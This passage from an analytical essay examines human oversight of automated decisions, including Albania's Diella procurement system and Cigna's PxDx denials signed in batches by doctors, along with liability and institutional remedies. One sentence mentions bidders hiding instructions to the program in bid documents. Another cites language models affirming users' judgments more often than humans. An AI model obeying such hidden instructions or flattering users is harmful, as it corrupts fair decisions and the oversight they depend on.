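Another reply is that human authors can themselves make people less free. In the republican tradition of political philosophy, people are unfree when someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person is kind. A builder who depends on public contracts and has to stay on good terms with the procurement officer is unfree in this sense. Replacing the officer with an impartial automated system could leave the builder freer, because the system has no will that the builder must please and can't demand a favour or punish a firm for supporting the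 wrong party.

This is a strong point in a country where people suspect officials of selling contracts, and it shows why requiring a human to decide can reassure academics more than bidders. But somebody still controls the system. If an agency can quietly change how the software scores quality, its staff have power over every bidder in the country at once, and a bidder may not know whose favour to seek. The investigation of the agency behind Diella makes this a practical concern, although the allegations are unproven. Frost starts from the same republican ideal of freedom but reaches the opposite conclusion, because she thinks an administration's internal arguments help protect citizens from arbitrary power.

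Whether automation makes people freer therefore depends on who can alter the system and whether others can see the changes. Making the system unalterable would prevent officials from abusing it, but citizens could not change it either, and would have to live under rules that are no longer theirs.

### Results

The simplest reply is that people want a sound roof at a fair price and do not care who chose it. If bribery adds €100,000 to the cost, a system without bribery would save the town enough to pay several teachers, and it would be odd to turn that down so that a person could decide.

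For ordinary contracts, this seems right. A human author adds little value to a contract for one roof, and a modest improvement in price or honesty should outweigh it. The same reasoning is much less attractive for a decision to go to war or to change the voting age. A people that left such a choice to a wiser system would have stopped governing itself, even if the results were good.

There are no results from Albania yet. The AI specialist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia told the news agency AFP that large language models have biases and that there is no reason to believe one would solve corruption. A firm can't bribe a program, but the firm could bribe the people who maintain it, or submit bid documents with hidden instructions to the program. Rama's own figures show that older methods can work. He says that contracts negotiated directly, without prior notice or competition, fell from 31% of procurement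 procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year, and Diella can explain little, if any, of that drop.

### A test for authorship

A collective decision has human authors if it meets three conditions:

- **People acting for the public set its ends.** They decide what the decision is meant to achieve and how much each aim counts.
- **People acting for the public can revise or revoke it.** They need the legal power to change both the decision and the system behind it, and enough understanding to know when they should.
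- **An officeholder makes any remaining judgment their own.** Where the ends leave something open, a person who holds public office knows the grounds, could decide otherwise, and would defend the choice as a choice made for the public.

The last condition still allows an official to read a system's analysis, agree with it and adopt it, as ministers do with memos from their staff.

| Decision | Did the public's representatives set the ends? | Can they revise or revoke it? | Did an officeholder make the remaining judgment their own? |
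|---|---|---|---|
| A program calculates income tax from a formula in a statute | Yes | Yes | Nothing remained to judge |
| A system scores roofs on price and guaranteed lifespan, using the council's weights | Yes | Yes | Nothing remained to judge |
| An official studies both designs and chooses Company B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A system marks quality as it sees fit, and an official signs without reading | Only partly | Yes | No |
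| An official takes a bribe and chooses Company B | Yes, but the official ignored them | Yes | No, because the official served a private end |

If Albania's new procurement system works as Rama describes, whether officials actually decide the awards will depend on how they use Diella's evaluations. An official who can't explain why one design deserved 90 points will not have decided the award, even if it is legally theirs.

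Rules therefore need human authors, but individual decisions need them only where the rules leave open what the public wants. Applying a settled rule to measurable facts needs no human author, however much money is involved. A town could also reduce the number of decisions that need one by turning repeated judgments into rules. If officials have decided ten times that a roof that lasts ten years longer is worth an extra month of closure, the council could adopt this as a rule and let the software apply it.

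Many small decisions can add up to a policy that nobody chose. Rama says that small and medium-sized firms win 93% of Albania's public contracts. Suppose a new system gives slightly higher quality marks to firms with long records, and after five years the figure has fallen to 60%. Each award might look reasonable, yet no official would have decided to cut smaller firms' share. To take responsibility for that policy, officials would have to review the totals regularly and either accept the change publicly or alter the rules.

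## Insurance denials signed by doctors: one practice under six tests

An official who signs a computer's decision without reading it is not its author. Journalists have accused doctors in American health insurance of signing refusals to pay in this way, about 5,000 times a day, under a process called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"). The insurer Cigna has used PxDx to decide whether to pay for certain tests and treatments.

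The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described the process in March 2023, using internal documents and interviews with former staff. Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses for which it accepts each procedure. Software checks the diagnosis and procedure on a patient's bill against the list. If they match, Cigna can pay automatically. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims, who signs refusals in batches. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 refusals took 10 seconds.

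The list made it cheap to refuse claims. Without it, a nurse and a doctor normally had to look at a claim before Cigna could refuse it on medical grounds. That review could cost a few hundred dollars, so it often made sense to pay small bills without checking them. In 2014 Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the list, after its staff estimated that doing so would lead to 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal.

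According to the documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken about 25,000 hours, or two months' work for about 72 full-time doctors.

One refusal that year went to Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland with persistent bone pain. His own doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D, and a blood test confirmed it. Cigna would not pay the $350 bill because the test was not "medically necessary". When van Terheyden appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although doctors need the test to find one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer decided it had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

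### Cigna's defence and the lawsuits

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It says it created PxDx to speed up payments and that patients don't go without care, because the review comes after the treatment. It also said that only "a small subset" of services goes through the process (quoted in Hilton, *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*). In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides, Cigna disputes the figure of 1.2 seconds without offering another. It says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal. In an earlier motion, Cigna (2024) argued that the process simply identifies claims the company has a right to refuse.

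That filing belongs to a lawsuit that Cigna members brought in California in July 2023. The March 2025 ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), dismissed the claim that Cigna owed the patients money, because none of them had identified the plan terms that covered the treatment. But it let some of them continue with the claim that the wrong decision-maker had refused them. By their account, their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The judge held that Cigna could not keep that promise by letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". So patients may have a case about who decided even if they can't show that the decision was wrong.

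At that stage the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, and nobody has proved them yet. Two named plaintiffs remain, after the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) removed a third in August. That month both sides proposed in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that the plaintiffs ask by 29 October to represent other patients and that Cigna respond in January 2027. The trial date is 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

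A case against UnitedHealth raises the different question of whether the software decided anything. The plaintiffs allege that the company used an AI program called nH Predict to deny them coverage in violation of their insurance agreements, according to *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026). *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's) reports that the denials concerned care after a hospital stay for members of Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of public health insurance for older and disabled Americans. The plaintiffs say the tool overrode physicians' decisions. *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's) quotes UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum as replying that the tool is only a guide to the care a patient may need and does not determine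 coverage.

Cigna's list applies a fixed rule to the codes on a bill, whereas nH Predict makes a forecast about a particular patient, which staff could weigh or simply obey. One way to find out which they did would be to check how often coverage ended at the predicted time for patients whose own doctors disagreed with the forecast. Magistrate Judge Elkins expects the case to be ready for trial in December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

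### What the law asks of the doctor

California law has long allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Cigna argued that it complied because its doctors approved or denied the claims. The judge disagreed, reasoning that if the allegations were true, the algorithm was refusing the claims, and a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on each could not even oversee it.

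The older rule specifies who must decide, but little about how. California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, has filled this gap since January 2025. The doctor must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the patient's individual circumstances. Software may not refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and may not base its output only on data about a group. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". That argument would do little to help Cigna under the new act, which also covers other software tools.

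Other states passed similar laws in 2025. Maryland's resembles California's. Texas bars insurers' reviewers from letting an automated system make an adverse decision, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial individually and not to rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

These laws make it harder to defend a doctor who only clicks. But none of them sets a minimum time for a review or requires an insurer to show that its doctors improve the decisions. California requires insurers to check periodically how well their software performs, but the software can improve without the doctors reviewing claims any more carefully. State insurance laws also generally don't apply when an employer pays its workers' medical bills itself and hires a company like Cigna to run the plan. Most Americans with insurance through work are in such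 plans.

Requiring a doctor also costs money. The California judge pointed out that people in the state can no longer choose a lower premium in exchange for letting software decide. The requirement is worth the higher premium to patients only if the doctor contributes something.

### What the doctors contributed

The answer depends on the purpose. The following verdicts assume that the reporting on PxDx is accurate, which Cigna disputes.

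A doctor who signs every refusal fails the test for error correction, because the doctor never changes a decision. The practice could still make few errors if the list is good. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed the process, told ProPublica that it was meant to stop payment for care that Cigna considered unnecessary or even harmful.

Appeals can't show how often the list is wrong. In an internal document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. In a letter to Cigna reported by ProPublica, the congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers cited a success rate of about 80% for appeals against another kind of refusal, in which the insurer denies approval before treatment. If 5% of the 300,000 patients appealed and 80% of those appeals succeeded, 12,000 refusals were wrong and 3,000 were right. Nobody would know whether the other 285,000 were right, so the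 list's error rate could be anywhere from 4% to 99%. To narrow that range, independent doctors would have to review a random sample of refusals with the full patient records.

There is also slight evidence that successful appeals did not change the list. The outside reviewer ruled in van Terheyden's favour in late June 2022. That September, Samantha Dababneh, one of the two remaining California plaintiffs, had a vitamin D test, and Cigna refused to pay for it after a PxDx review. Her symptoms may have been different from van Terheyden's, and the refusal may have been right. But if the list was wrong about vitamin D, correcting it would have helped every patient with the same codes, while a careful doctor could have helped only the patient whose claim they were reviewing.

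A correct list would not provide individual judgment. Suppose a vitamin D test is useless for 99 out of 100 patients with a certain complaint, but the hundredth has had weight-loss surgery, which can make the vitamin harder to absorb. Leaving that complaint off the list is sensible, but the hundredth patient still needs the test. A doctor who read her records would see why. Cigna's doctors had the power to approve payment, but former employees said the doctors saw no patient records, and they had about a second for each case. Cigna also sent every medical director a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. The scorecards don't prove that Cigna punished anyone for stopping to read, but they didn't encourage doctors to do so.

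Whether patients received a justification depends mostly on the letters. The true reason for a PxDx refusal would be "We do not pay for this test with this diagnosis code", and a patient could answer it by showing that the code was wrong. Cigna says its PxDx letters list the codes and the policy it applied, but van Terheyden found the wording of his letter vague. A letter that says "not medically necessary" above a doctor's signature also wrongly implies that the doctor considered the patient's condition and reached that conclusion. An unsigned letter that gave the codes would justify the refusal better than a signed one that didn't.

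The practice also fails the test for dignity, because patients could not respond before Cigna refused to pay. This matters less than it did for Uber's drivers, who lost their income while they waited. For a $350 bill, a fair hearing afterwards might be enough, and hearing every patient first could cost more than paying many of the bills. But former employees said Cigna knew that many people would rather pay than appeal. A later hearing does little for patients if it is so much trouble to get that they give up.

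The signature does contribute to accountability by attaching a named, licensed doctor to each refusal. A regulator could hold that doctor liable even though nobody reviewed the claim. The doctors could have refused to sign judgments they had not made, so it is fair to blame them for signing. But they lacked the records and time to discover that van Terheyden's test was justified, and the people who wrote the list and designed the process should answer for that. The California plaintiffs sued Cigna and not its doctors, so the company would be answerable without any signature.

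The authorship argument has little force here, because a private insurer that refuses to pay for a blood test is carrying out a contract, not deciding in the public's name. California's citizens did decide, through their legislature, that a doctor must make such refusals. The argument is somewhat stronger for Medicare Advantage, where public money pays for benefits that the law defines. People acting for the public should at least set the rules on what those plans must cover.

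### People who think a doctor decided

Cigna's letters may also have misled patients about what to dispute. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) ask whether it matters that a human appears to be making a decision, apart from whether one actually is. Appearance matches reality when a judge decides a case in open court or a machine visibly sells a train ticket. But a process may seem to involve human judgment when software decides, or may seem automated when people do the work out of sight. *Strange Loops* argues that such mismatches make it harder for individuals to decide how to deal with a system and for society to regulate it.

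According to ProPublica, PxDx appeared to involve human judgment, but software was making the decisions. A patient who thinks a doctor judged her case will probably ask her own doctor to write about her symptoms. If she knew the software had found no match for her diagnosis code, she could ask the clinic to check the code, or complain to the regulator about the list. Regulators can make the same mistake. If they check only that a licensed doctor signed each refusal, they will conclude the insurer is obeying the law.

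The California lawsuit shows how hard it is for patients to tell who or what denied their claims, even when they are given the name of the process. Six people were suing over PxDx by 2024, but Cigna produced evidence that it had denied three of them through other processes, and they had no evidence to rebut this. Another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, received a letter in 2016 saying that PxDx had reviewed his claim, but he says he learned what that meant only from ProPublica's article in 2023. The judge held that the letter should have alerted him and dismissed two of his legal claims as too late, but let a third go ahead because its time limit could depend on what Rentsch actually knew.

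### Evidence for the six tests

Each purpose has its own evidence, and each has a sign that looks like evidence but isn't.

| Purpose | Test | Evidence that an overseer meets it | Misleading sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correction | The overseer fixes more outputs than they spoil | Independent checks of a random sample, comparing results before and after review | The override rate: a low one fits both an accurate system and an overseer who never looks |
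| Justification | The reasons could have changed the result, the overseer accepts them, and the affected person can answer them | Different results in cases that differ only in the stated reason, and the same reasons applied to the next similar case | A well-written letter with a signature |
| Dignity | The affected person learns the case against them and can answer, before the decision takes effect, to someone who considers the answer and can change the result | Records of contact before the decision, including answers that changed it | A small number of appeals |
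| Individual judgment | The overseer may depart from the rule, sees facts the system lacks, has time, and faces no penalty for departing | Logs showing that overseers open files, and exceptions that rest on facts in them | The overseer's professional qualifications |
| Accountability | The person who answers for a failure had the information, time, power and training to prevent it | A record of who could have changed what, and sanctions that reach those people | A name on the decision |
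| Authorship | People acting for the public set the ends and can revise the decision, and an officeholder makes any remaining judgment their own | An officeholder who can explain the choice and defend it as the public's | An officeholder's legal power to decide |

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. Overseers need a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and "fitting intentions", meaning a commitment to reducing risks for the people affected. The first three match parts of the table, especially the row on individual judgment. The paper also supports the warning about override rates. In Poland, employment advisers could override a program that sorted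 job seekers into categories, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited it. A low override rate in those offices would not have been evidence that the program was accurate.

The EDPS defines success more narrowly, calling oversight "meaningful" only if it improves the quality of the system's decisions. An honest explanation or a fair hearing that left the result unchanged would not count. The table includes both because people may be owed them anyway.

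The EDPS goes further than the table on intentions. An overseer could have the information, time and power to help a patient and still prefer to save the company money. The paper describes experiments on hiring and lending that the European Commission's research centre ran with 1,400 professionals, in which employees tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Cigna's doctors work for the company that pays if they approve a claim. Anyone assessing them should therefore also ask what their employer rewards, and compare their decisions with those of outside reviewers who gain nothing from a refusal.

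The EDPS also says that the time a reviewer needs depends on the task. A second or so may be enough to confirm that a diagnosis is missing from a list, but judging whether a patient needed a blood test takes longer. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS says the organisation should presume that the system is deciding on its own. If Cigna had applied that presumption to PxDx, it would have had to treat the 300,000 refusals as the software's decisions and provide effective oversight for them, regardless of who signed them.

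## Where the purposes conflict

If the reporting on PxDx is accurate, giving Cigna's doctors the patients' records and enough time to read them would have served several purposes. But some purposes conflict, so an organisation that equips or rewards its overseers to serve one purpose can make them worse at serving another.

### Exceptions that count as errors

Suppose a benefits agency's software makes 10,000 repayment decisions. It applies the rule wrongly in 300 cases. In another 200, it applies the rule correctly but the result is unjust, as it would be for a parent whose childminding agency went bankrupt and lost its records. Reviewers correct 180 of the 300 mistakes, make an exception in all 200 unjust cases, and leave the other correct decisions unchanged.

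The agency's managers count errors by comparing each final decision with the rule. They find 320 errors, made up of 120 software mistakes that the team missed and 200 exceptions that it made. The software alone would have made 300 errors. Another team that corrected the same 180 mistakes but never made an exception would have only 120. By this count the first team looks worse than no reviewers at all, and its members will soon learn to stop making exceptions.

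The agency could ask reviewers, when they change a decision, to record whether the software misapplied the rule or the rule was wrong for the case, and count only the misapplications when it measures errors. A panel could then check the reasons for a sample of the exceptions, since reviewers might otherwise pass off mistakes as exceptions. Leaving exceptions out of the error count removes the penalty for making them, but the panel has no list of right answers to check against.

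The software may also influence reviewers whom nobody scores. Green cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. When software ignores something important, Green proposes adding it or no longer using the software. That works for considerations people can list in advance, but equity is largely meant to address considerations nobody anticipated.

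### Blame for disagreeing with the machine

Accountability can discourage error correction if overseers face more blame for overriding a system than for following it. Suppose a doctor must choose between two diagnoses and thinks there is a 70% chance that the AI has picked the wrong one. Overriding it is better for the patient. But if a mistaken override would cost the doctor $100,000 and mistakenly following the AI would cost $10,000, the expected cost is $30,000 for overriding and $7,000 for following. A doctor who wants to minimise that cost will override only if

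*p* > *B*ₒ / (*B*ₒ + *B*_f)

Here *p* is the probability that the AI is wrong, *B*ₒ is the harm to the doctor from a mistaken override, and *B*_f is the harm from mistakenly following the AI. In this example the doctor has to be 91% sure that the AI is wrong before overriding it. If the two harms were equal, the threshold would be 50%, which also produces the fewest errors.

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau predicted in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that malpractice law would create this imbalance. They argue that once a machine diagnoses better than the average doctor, courts will expect doctors to use it. A doctor who overrides the machine then takes "a terrible malpractice risk", and insurers will be reluctant to allow overrides.

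Recent experiments partly support the prediction. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, told participants about a woman with ovarian cancer whose chemotherapy had harmed her. The versions differed in which dose the hospital's AI had recommended and whether the doctor had followed its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The 1,202 Americans gave these average ratings:

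| | The AI had recommended this dose | The AI had recommended against it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor gave the standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Doctor gave a nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Doctors scored about 0.4 points higher when their dose matched the AI's advice, whichever dose they gave. The 248 German physicians in the study were more lenient, and were clearly harsher only on a doctor who gave a nonstandard dose against the AI's advice. The effect is modest, since even that doctor scored above the midpoint of 4 in every group. The participants took part in 2023 and 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

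In another experiment, mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that the radiologist's defence was weaker if an AI had found the abnormality. When both had missed a brain bleed, half of the jurors sided with the patient. That share fell to a third when the researchers told jurors how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong.

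It is less certain that doctors change their behaviour because of this. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, an interview study, only three of 20 professionals worried about the legal consequences of not following an AI. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites a report that the body handling negligence claims for England's health service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

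Froomkin and colleagues consider two changes to the law. The first would make doctors liable for overriding the AI only if the decision was grossly negligent, but keep them liable for failing to override it when necessary. If this cut the cost of a mistaken override to $1,000 in the example, the doctor would override whenever the chance of an AI error exceeded 9%, and many patients would lose a correct diagnosis. The second change, which they prefer, would define proper care as the machine plus a meaningful review by a doctor. A court would then judge an override on its facts, without presuming that the machine was right. This comes closer to equal blame, but it means paying for both the doctor and the machine.

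Courts would also need evidence of what the doctor was thinking. *Augmentation or erosion?* advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, with a reason other than that the system made it. This helps only if the reasons are real, and they may not be, because overseers also learn to do whatever looks careful. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 study in which nearly 75% of mock jurors found that a radiologist who made a mistake after reviewing a scan once had failed in the duty of care. When the radiologist made the same mistake after reviewing the scan twice, 53% did. A hospital might therefore require a second review to protect itself in court, whether or not the review finds more disease.

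### The easiest person to blame

Accountability can also conflict with fairness to the overseer, who is often easier to name than the people who had more control.

When the cathedral of Notre-Dame caught fire in 2019, the alarm system showed the employee on duty only that there was a fire, not where. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the employee was alone on his third day in the job. He sent a guard, who climbed to the wrong attic. He then phoned his manager, who didn't answer. More than 30 minutes passed before anyone called the fire brigade. The employee could have called it at once, but other people had designed the vague message, the slow procedure and the training.

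Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested an innocent Black man because of a mistaken face recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined two officers. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. Green would blame an operator less if the agency should not have been using the system or could not reasonably expect people to oversee it.

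Chiodo and colleagues suggest sharing liability, as British courts did for workers who developed a fatal cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could tell which employer's fibres had caused the disease, so an employer responsible for 30% of a worker's exposure paid 30% of the damages. Courts could divide the damages this way because years of exposure are easy to count, but nobody can measure how much a vague alarm message contributed to a fire.

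Making the organisation pay the whole sum avoids that calculation and keeps an employee on his third day from becoming a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure he had little control over. But it does not resolve the conflict for victims who want a person to answer for the harm.

### Working closely with the machine

Chiodo and colleagues identify another conflict, which depends on how much the person and the program interact. They treat the person as an "oracle", a term from computability theory for an outside source of answers that a program can consult. A question to the person is a "real query" only if the answer could change the program's output. They distinguish three arrangements, which they illustrate with a route planner:

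- **Trivial monitoring:** the program asks no real queries, and the driver can only accept or reject its route.
- **Endpoint action:** the program asks one real query at the end, such as whether the driver wants the fastest route or the one that uses the least fuel.
- **Involved interaction:** the program can ask any number of real queries. It might ask why the driver is travelling, and end up suggesting the train.

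Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction for important decisions, because it gives the person more chances to notice problems and change the result. But involved interaction also makes it harder to find out afterwards who caused a mistake. If a doctor answers 20 yes-or-no questions from a diagnostic program, there are more than a million possible sets of answers. An investigator can run the program again with the seventh answer changed, but can't know how the doctor would then have answered the remaining 13 questions.

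They call this an unavoidable trade-off between explainability and responsibility. They use "explainability" both for how well the overseer understands the system and for how well an outsider can trace what the overseer contributed. Interaction improves the overseer's understanding but makes their contribution harder to trace. So the conflict is between helping the overseer understand the decision and enabling an investigator to tell who was at fault.

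The doctor could record a provisional diagnosis at a few points, which would show roughly where the reasoning went wrong. A hospital that is liable for the joint result can also compensate the patient without working out how much the doctor and the program each contributed. The trade-off is therefore unavoidable mainly where the purpose of the law is to punish an individual.

### Errors that other people pay for

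A human decision can serve dignity or authorship and still be less accurate than an algorithm's. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites an experiment in which people who saw an algorithm's advice predicted better than people who didn't, but worse than the algorithm alone.

Suppose a tribunal decides 1,000 disability claims. Software would get 20 wrong and human judges 50, so having judges decide them all would produce 30 more errors. The tribunal could let claimants choose. If 300 of them asked for a judge, there would be about nine extra errors, all affecting people who had accepted the risk. This works well when the person who wants a human decision also bears the risk of error. It does not work for bail, where a mistaken release may harm somebody who had no say, or for weapons, where requiring a human decision could kill civilians whom an automated weapon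 would have spared. A legislature then has to decide how many extra errors to accept in order to keep human decisions, and defend that choice to the people those errors may harm.

Another option is to have a human decide with advice from an AI. This may improve accuracy but weaken authorship. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), AI recommendations that came with reasoning influenced people's moral judgments about as much as social pressure from other humans did, while unexplained recommendations had less influence. An official can adopt a good argument from an AI and still be the author of the decision. But if equally fluent reasons for the opposite decision would also have persuaded the official, the judgment is hardly the official's own. An agency could test for this by giving some officials the opposite advice in practice cases.

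### Green's case against oversight rules

Green thinks that requiring human oversight can be worse than useless, citing evidence that people mostly can't correct algorithms reliably. The requirement makes a faulty system look safe, so an agency can adopt a system that the public would otherwise have rejected. The agency can then promote the system's strengths but play down its role when criticized. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, but told critics it was only a "second opinion".

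Green uses the Loomis ruling as an example of a contradiction in such rules. The court allowed the score partly because it seemed not to have changed the sentence. But a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that isn't allowed to change any.

Green adds that even if overseers caught every false match from a police face recognition system, the police could still track people wherever they went, and critics would find the system harder to oppose.

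Green would replace these rules with "institutional oversight" in two stages. First, an agency would have to show in writing that the use shouldn't be banned outright, that the algorithm is reliable enough for the stakes, and that the decision doesn't depend too much on human discretion. Where a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. Where it needs little discretion and the algorithm is reliable, the agency should rely mainly on the algorithm. In between, people should decide unless research shows that the algorithm helps them. An agency that wants human overseers would have to test them in experiments before adopting the system and keep monitoring them afterwards.

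In the second stage, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Green models this stage on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology, discuss it at an open meeting and get the city council's approval before using it.

### The case for keeping individual overseers

Green's evidence is mainly about error correction. It doesn't show that people are bad at hearing an accused driver or deciding whether a family deserves an exception. A council that approves a system can't do either for somebody whose payment stops months later.

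The evidence is mixed even on whether oversight corrects errors. In an evaluation Green mentions, staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. The judges in Dane County also made better bail decisions than they would have by following the risk score's recommendations. Green's proposal allows for such cases, because it would keep overseers who can be shown to help.

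Democratic approval can also legitimise a bad system, perhaps more effectively than a token reviewer can. The Dutch parliament passed the law behind the childcare benefits affair, while some case managers warned of the harm. Voters may approve a system that works well for most people but badly for a small group. Individual overseers are one way to bring that group's problems to the people in charge, provided somebody has to respond.

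Green is therefore right that an agency should have to prove that its overseers catch errors before it relies on them to do so. But even a properly approved system needs people to deal with individual cases.

### Dividing the purposes

Many of these conflicts arise because one person is supposed to do everything. Baum and Laux discuss the case where the same person is both a gate and a switch, as the driver of a self-driving car can be. They think that taking part in a process makes a person familiar with it but can also make them lose the critical distance needed to oversee it. Laux (2024), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, also warns that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives.

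Baum and Laux propose two remedies. An organisation can put independent people at other levels, with one checking individual decisions, another looking for patterns across many, and a third checking compliance with the law. Where one person has to do both jobs, the system can flag when their judgment differs from an independent benchmark. Baum and Laux accept that neither remedy removes the tension completely.

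The same approach can divide the six purposes. A benefits agency might arrange them like this:

| Who | Purpose | When they act | What they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Authorship | Before the system starts, and when results come in | Power to change the rules or withdraw the system |
| Auditor | Error correction | On random samples of decisions | Full records, and power to have faults fixed |
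| Hearing officer | Justification, dignity, individual judgment | Before a serious decision takes effect, or on appeal from a minor one | Time with the person, and power to depart from the rule |
| Named executive | Accountability | Throughout | Money, and authority to stop the system |

The hearing officer could now make all 200 exceptions from the first example without worsening an error score, because the auditor measures the software, not the officer. The auditor could report that the software is wrong without risking a lawsuit over any particular case. It would be fair to blame the executive for a missing safeguard, because the executive had the money and authority to provide it. Human decisions might still be less accurate than the software's, but the legislature would be openly responsible for accepting that.

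Lawmakers already make some of these choices, though not always clearly. According to Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, American bills that require a human in the loop differ on whether the person decides from the start, steps in only on request, or hears appeals.

The people in the table also have to talk to one another. *What It Means to Be Human in the Automated State* (Fink and Morozova, 2026) presents a symposium that includes several essays on the limits of human oversight. In one of them, *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that good oversight depends on relationships among the professionals who use an AI system, its developers and the people it affects. Professionals who consult an AI instead of a colleague may hear less disagreement. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgments 49% more often than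 humans did. On this view, a hearing officer who works alone with a program will slowly become a worse overseer, however well the agency has defined the job.

### Who answers for the whole

One objection is that if everyone has one part of the job, nobody is responsible for the whole. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used automation to raise unlawful debts against welfare recipients, shows the danger. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Canberra Monologues* recounts that when ministers and department heads were asked to account for the harm, they blamed each other and the system.

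A divided agency could fail in the same way even if everyone did their job properly. Suppose the software gets 200 of 10,000 decisions wrong, and 150 of those errors affect the 500 self-employed claimants, whose income varies from month to month. The auditor checks 400 random cases, finds about eight errors and reports a rate of 2%, which looks fine unless somebody breaks it down by occupation. Hearing officers correct the decision for each self-employed person who appeals. The legislature hears that errors are rare and that appeals work. Nobody learns that the software gets 30% of self-employed claimants' decisions wrong, and many of those claimants never appeal.

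The named executive should therefore be responsible for bringing together the audit results and the reasons for successful appeals, comparing them by group, and fixing or stopping the system when they reveal a pattern. One person can do this because it doesn't involve reviewing 10,000 cases. But an executive may prefer not to find expensive faults, so the auditor and hearing officers should also report directly to the legislature, and the executive should have to respond publicly to their findings by a fixed date.

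Making one person responsible for every purpose would not solve the problem either. Each PxDx refusal had a single doctor's name on it, and that doctor could not have explained why the list excluded the test. Dividing the purposes among several people costs more, and a town with three benefits staff can't employ a separate auditor and hearing officer. It could share them with neighbouring towns, as long as nobody hears an appeal against their own decision.
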